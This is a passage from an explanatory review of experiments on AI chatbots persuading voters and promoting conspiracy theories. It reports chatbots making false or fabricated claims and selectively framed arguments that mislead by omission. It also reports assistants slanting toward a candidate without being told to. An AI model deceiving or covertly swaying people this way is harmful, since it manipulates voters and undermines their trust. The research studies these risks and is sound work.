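The rater may also have been biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several studies in which language models' writing on American political issues leaned left, and a model with that slant might rate right-wing arguments more harshly. The websites the rater consults could also affect its ratings. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning AI fact-checker, each restricted to its own set of web sources. Both labelled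 most headlines correctly, but the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate in both of the paper's studies. The choice of sources therefore does affect an AI fact-checker's verdicts, although the effect here was small. The result also modestly supports the idea that right-leaning sources contain more errors.

Lin and colleagues write that the American gap "cannot be dismissed as resulting from bias" in the ratings. This is reasonable if it means bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A rater with a strong general dislike of right-wing arguments should have produced more than a 2-point gap in Canada, and the mixed panel should have objected to at least some of its evaluations. But neither check would have detected a milder bias, or one specific to Trump.

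No experiment has separated these explanations, and they could all be partly true. Most plausibly, Trump's record explains much of the difference between the US and the other two countries, while the training text or the rater explains the smaller gap found in all three.

### Whether inaccuracy helped

The election experiments show no sign that false claims helped persuade people. The question arises because Hackenburg and colleagues had found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. The pro-Trump chatbot was far less accurate than the pro-Harris one and, if anything, slightly less persuasive, and the pattern was similar in Canada and Poland. In the US, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character.

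These comparisons can't establish the effect of inaccuracy because the researchers did not randomise accuracy. The two candidates' chatbots differed in much more than accuracy, as did conversations about policy and character. Within a conversation, accuracy also depended on what the participant brought up. A referee suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation, which the researchers left for future work.

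Some of the same researchers have since run a similar experiment, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). They had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot, which they randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory and allowed to lie. With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The two effects were not significantly different, even though the claims for the conspiracies had an average accuracy of 67.5 and the claims against them 87.0. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy.

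The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the conspiracies, the accuracy of its claims rose to 85.6 and its effect fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Its effect when arguing against them hardly changed, at 11.0. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't promote the conspiracy or even argued against it. But when it did promote the theory, it still had only 64% of its earlier effect. The groups compared were recruited separately rather than randomly assigned, though differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

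So lying helps when the conclusion is false and there is little honest evidence for it, as was the case for nearly all the conspiracy theories. But there are plenty of true things to say in favour of almost any major candidate. An instruction to stick to the truth would therefore probably weaken a campaign's chatbot much less than one promoting conspiracy theories.

Chatbots that made more false claims weren't necessarily more persuasive, either. In the last of the four experiments, Costello and colleagues used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. About 41% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made for conspiracies were false, compared with 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet Claude raised belief by 23.2 points and Gemini by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies despite its instructions.

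People don't seem to be good at noticing when a chatbot is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for the right or wrong answer to questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. Arguing for the right answer was an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Without feedback on whether they had been right, participants went along 48% of the time with a chatbot that was always wrong, and 38% of the time with one that was always right. The questions weren't political, but voters don't get feedback after a political conversation either.

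Accurate claims can also add up to a misleading argument. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o raised belief even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, by 11.5 points with the standard version. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand warns that election arguments built on accurate claims can also "mislead by omission". Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time would miss this. The Perplexity rater sometimes marked down one-sided paragraphs, but it did so inconsistently and recorded the problem as inaccuracy.

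## How long the shifts lasted and what they mean for real campaigns

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again in the month before the election to see whether their preferences had drifted back. Of the 2,306 people who had talked with a chatbot, 1,936 (84%) answered, on average 41 days after the conversation. Those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were about as likely to answer as those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The Canadian and Polish experiments, where the shifts were larger, had no such follow-up.

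About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained at follow-up. This estimate comes from a regression that predicts each person's rating change at follow-up from their rating change during the conversation, adjusting for their starting rating. The slope, called the persistence coefficient, estimates the fraction of the immediate change that remained. It was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44).

Suppose two Trump supporters both start at 80. One moves to 70 after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the other stays at 80. A coefficient of 0.34 means that at follow-up the first person will be, on average, 3.4 points closer to Harris than the second. At that rate, about 1 point of the original 2.9-point gap between the two groups remains.

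People who didn't come back might have reverted more than those who did. The researchers repeated the analysis under the pessimistic assumption that all the dropouts had returned to their original rating. The coefficient fell to 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33), which would leave a shift of about 0.7 points.

### How solid is the one-third figure?

A simpler test is to compare the two randomised groups at follow-up, ignoring individual changes. By then, the gap in candidate preference was about 26% of its original size and not significantly different from zero.

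This doesn't show that the effect had vanished. A gap of less than one point is hard to detect with fewer than 2,000 people, especially when their ratings could have changed for other reasons over six weeks. Lin and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating 400 scenarios in which part of an effect lasted. The direct comparison found a significant lasting effect in only 41% of them, while the persistence coefficient found one in 85%.

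But the coefficient's extra precision depends on assuming there was no confounding. The researchers randomised which chatbot people talked to, but could not randomise how much each person's rating changed. They acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that confounding is very unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart, which left little time for anything else to change someone's mind.

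That deals well with worries about outside events, but not with careless answers. Someone whose usual answer is 70 might click 60 at the start, then 70 after the conversation and 70 again at follow-up. In the regression, this is a 10-point change that lasted in full, although the conversation did nothing. Adjusting for the starting rating removes only part of this problem. If nobody's opinion ever changed and each answer contained a little random error, the first two answers would be equally good guides to the third. The regression would then give them equal weight, and the coefficient would be just under 0.5.

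The simulations don't address this, because their first two ratings contain no random error. Error in the second rating alone would push the coefficient down instead, so it is hard to say whether the real figure is too high or too low.

The two methods gave quite different estimates for vote choice. The persistence coefficients were 0.50 for voting for Harris and 0.63 for voting for Trump. In the direct comparison, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), almost the same gap as on the day of the conversation. The gap in voting for Trump was zero (−2.6 to 2.6). Both intervals are wide enough to include the values the coefficients imply, so the differences between the methods could all be noise. Still, the one-third figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

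Experiments on policy issues give firmer evidence that such shifts can last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained in one experiment and 42% in another. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower rate that public colleges charge local residents. Compared with a placebo video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the difference was 0.21 points, or 57% of the original effect. Careless answers can't have produced this difference, because it comes from comparing randomised groups.

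The fraction of the effect that lasts also depends on the measure. In the same experiment, the effect on the share of people who supported in-state tuition fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5. An opinion about tuition is also probably more likely to last five weeks than a slightly warmer view of Harris or Trump is during the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

### Comparison with advertising

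In their commentary on the two studies, Vargiu and Nai write that AI persuasion seems to operate "on a different scale" from political advertising. Lin and colleagues were more cautious when a referee pressed them on the comparison. In the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they add to their discussion that the effects were "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the US.

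Part of the disagreement comes from how the effects are measured. Advertising experiments usually compare people who saw an advertisement with people who saw something irrelevant, while the between-group difference combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. A fair comparison would therefore use roughly half of that difference, assuming both chatbots were about equally persuasive. Vargiu and Nai compare an American effect of 2 to 3 points with that of the average advertisement, but their figure appears to be the full between-group difference.

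The best benchmark for presidential advertising is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. They ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 campaign, testing 49 real advertisements while they were current. The comparison group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, the political advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found little evidence of large effects for particular advertisers or viewers.

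Campaigns' own tests give somewhat higher figures. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested their advertisements in survey experiments through the company Swayable. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed the results and later made six corrections in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), but these didn't change any of the conclusions. The table compares the approximate averages from those tests with half of each gap in stated votes from the chatbot experiments.

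| Message and election | Effect on stated vote, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One chatbot, US president 2024 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| One chatbot, Canada 2025 | 4.2 to 4.9 |
| One chatbot, Poland 2025, first round | 3.1 to 4.7 |
| One advertisement, US president 2016 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| One advertisement, US president 2020 | 0.8 |
| One advertisement, other US races 2020 | 1.2 |
| One advertisement, other US races 2018 | 2.3 |

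On this basis, the American chatbots shifted preferences perhaps one and a half to two times as much as a presidential advertisement. This fits the researchers' concession better than it fits "a different scale". The Canadian and Polish chatbots had much larger effects than any of the advertising averages, but those averages all come from the US, and Canadian or Polish voters might also respond more to advertisements than American voters do.

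Each person also spent about eight minutes with the chatbot, while a typical advertisement lasts 30 or 60 seconds. A campaign can show the same voter an advertisement many times, but the effects may not simply add up.

### Comparison with canvassing

Evidence on canvassing is less encouraging, partly because it comes from real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. In general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, this contact almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of people. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who draw on the same evidence, report effects close to zero across several channels of communication. The effects of early persuasion had worn off by election day, and attempts to persuade voters close to election day didn't work.

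The American follow-up is a closer match for these results than the chatbots' immediate effects, because field experiments on vote choice are concerned with what voters do on election day. In that follow-up, the direct comparison between two opposing chatbots found a gap of around 0.75 points on the preference scale, or less than 0.4 points for each, and the true gap could have been zero. The US data therefore don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a canvasser. The Canadian and Polish data might, if a third of the effects there lasted, but nobody has measured whether they did.

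Conversations have worked better on other subjects. In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which canvassers' conversations with voters produced large and lasting reductions in prejudice. Those results are partly why they expected dialogue with an AI to have a larger effect than an advertisement.

### Chatbots against a video

Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot and conventional persuasion in the same experiment, which avoids most of the problems with units. They randomly assigned 5,198 people from Prolific to a placebo video, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who had excelled at school but couldn't afford college. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study.

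The teacher's video raised support by 0.35 points immediately and by 0.20 points five weeks later, almost exactly as much as the chatbot did. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be a person.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were in-state tuition, access to restrooms for transgender people, and keeping the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour. The chatbot and the advertisements changed the share of supporters by about the same amount. On the five-point scale, the advertisements shifted opinions slightly more, by 0.06 points.

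These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conversation gives AI a large advantage, but the chatbots may not have been as persuasive as they could be. Their instructions drew on training materials for canvassers and included building rapport, showing vulnerability and acknowledging emotions. This approach resembles deep canvassing, which did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where facts and evidence worked best. The chatbots in the first experiment also wrote only 258 words in the median conversation, which left little room for evidence. A fact-heavy chatbot might have beaten the teacher, but we can't tell from this experiment.

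### Getting voters to talk

Participants in all these experiments were paid to take part. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to open a conversation with its chatbot, and Chen and colleagues tried to find out how much that would cost.

Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including about five cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering a $1 reward lowered that to $2.64, and recruiting on Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation.

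To turn these into a cost per persuaded voter, the researchers assumed that 5 in every 100 conversations would produce a lasting change, as in their first experiment. This gives $74, $53 and $48 respectively. They estimated $100 for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip.

The comparison with YouTube depends almost entirely on how much of an advertisement's effect is assumed to remain outside a survey experiment, where people have to watch it. The researchers put this question to 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median answer was 14% and lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% but left the chatbot's effect at 100%, which they acknowledge could overstate the chatbot's efficacy. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

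A smaller discount for the chatbot is reasonable, because people who type replies are at least paying attention. But no discount is too generous, especially since people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage in the researchers' transcripts than people who arrived through Meta. The calculation also counts "voters" who changed their minds about a policy. Changing a vote between two presidential candidates is harder, so a candidate's campaign should expect to pay more.

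Campaigns would also struggle to get many voters to talk to a chatbot. The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people, but only 73 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for 5,500 votes.

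The people who did respond might also be people a chatbot would sway less. In the election experiments, the chatbots moved opposing voters most, but those voters have the least reason to talk to the other side's chatbot. Lin and colleagues call this a major challenge. In exploratory analyses, they also found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics, and some evidence of smaller effects among older people. Both groups tend to vote at high rates, so the effects might have been smaller in a sample that matched actual voters.

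### What the experiments leave out

Real voters would usually know whose chatbot they were talking to, whereas the American participants thought theirs was neutral. That knowledge could make a campaign's chatbot less persuasive, since a warning about partisan bias weakened the chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Chen and colleagues' finding about labels is less relevant, because learning that a chatbot is an AI is different from learning that it works for your opponents.

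Nobody observed how participants voted, either. In the debriefing before election day, Lin and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and to change their interest in voting, and that its messages were not impartial advice. They also told them where to find reliable information. The debriefing was right, but it means the experiments can't show whether a shift of a few points on a survey would have lasted until the vote without it.

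In a real campaign, both sides could also use chatbots. If the chatbots were equally good and reached the same voters, most of the 10-point gap in Canada or Poland would cancel out. A campaign would have an advantage if it reached more voters than its opponent or was the only one using a chatbot.

Some of the limitations suggest that the effects could be larger in a real campaign. Participants had a single short conversation, and repeated ones might shift preferences more. The models are also old by now. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, a 2026 model moved people about twice as far as GPT-4o had in an earlier experiment, although the instructions were not identical.

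### A threat or a source of information?

One of the journal's referees thought readers might find the results "mildly reassuring". The chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, the referee wrote, whereas voters otherwise rely on cable news, social media posts and the theories of friends and relatives. AI could make it easier for people who don't follow politics closely to find out about the candidates. Lin and colleagues accepted the point and toned down their paper. They changed "threat" in the abstract to "important role", and the "dire consequences" for democracy to "profound" ones.

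This is a fair reading of the typical conversation, since a voter who moves a few points after hearing relevant evidence has done roughly what campaigns are supposed to make possible. The shift is less reassuring where the evidence was false or one-sided, and participants had no easy way to tell. A chatbot that argues for only one candidate also does a different job from one that answers questions about both.

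Vargiu and Nai note that even shifts of less than a point can matter in a close race, and they ask who will control the ability to produce them. They expect future rules to require disclosure of what developers train models to do and of when people are talking with an AI, and to limit political outreach. Lin and colleagues withheld the conversations and the chatbot's full code from the public out of concern that others could misuse them to build more persuasive models.

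The difficulty of attracting voters limits campaigns much more than it limits the companies that run popular chatbots, which already have an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025, and the number has grown since. These companies wouldn't have to pay for recruitment, so a conversation would cost them only the five cents needed to run the model. On the researchers' assumption of 5 lasting changes per 100 conversations, that is about $1 per persuaded person. The assumption is probably too optimistic for candidates, but even about $10 per person would be cheap.

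A slant of this kind wouldn't have to be deliberate, as the chatbots in Potter and colleagues' study leaned towards Biden without being told to. Users of a general-purpose assistant also have little reason to think it is working for a candidate, so the conditions would be closer to those of the election experiments than a campaign's chatbot could achieve.
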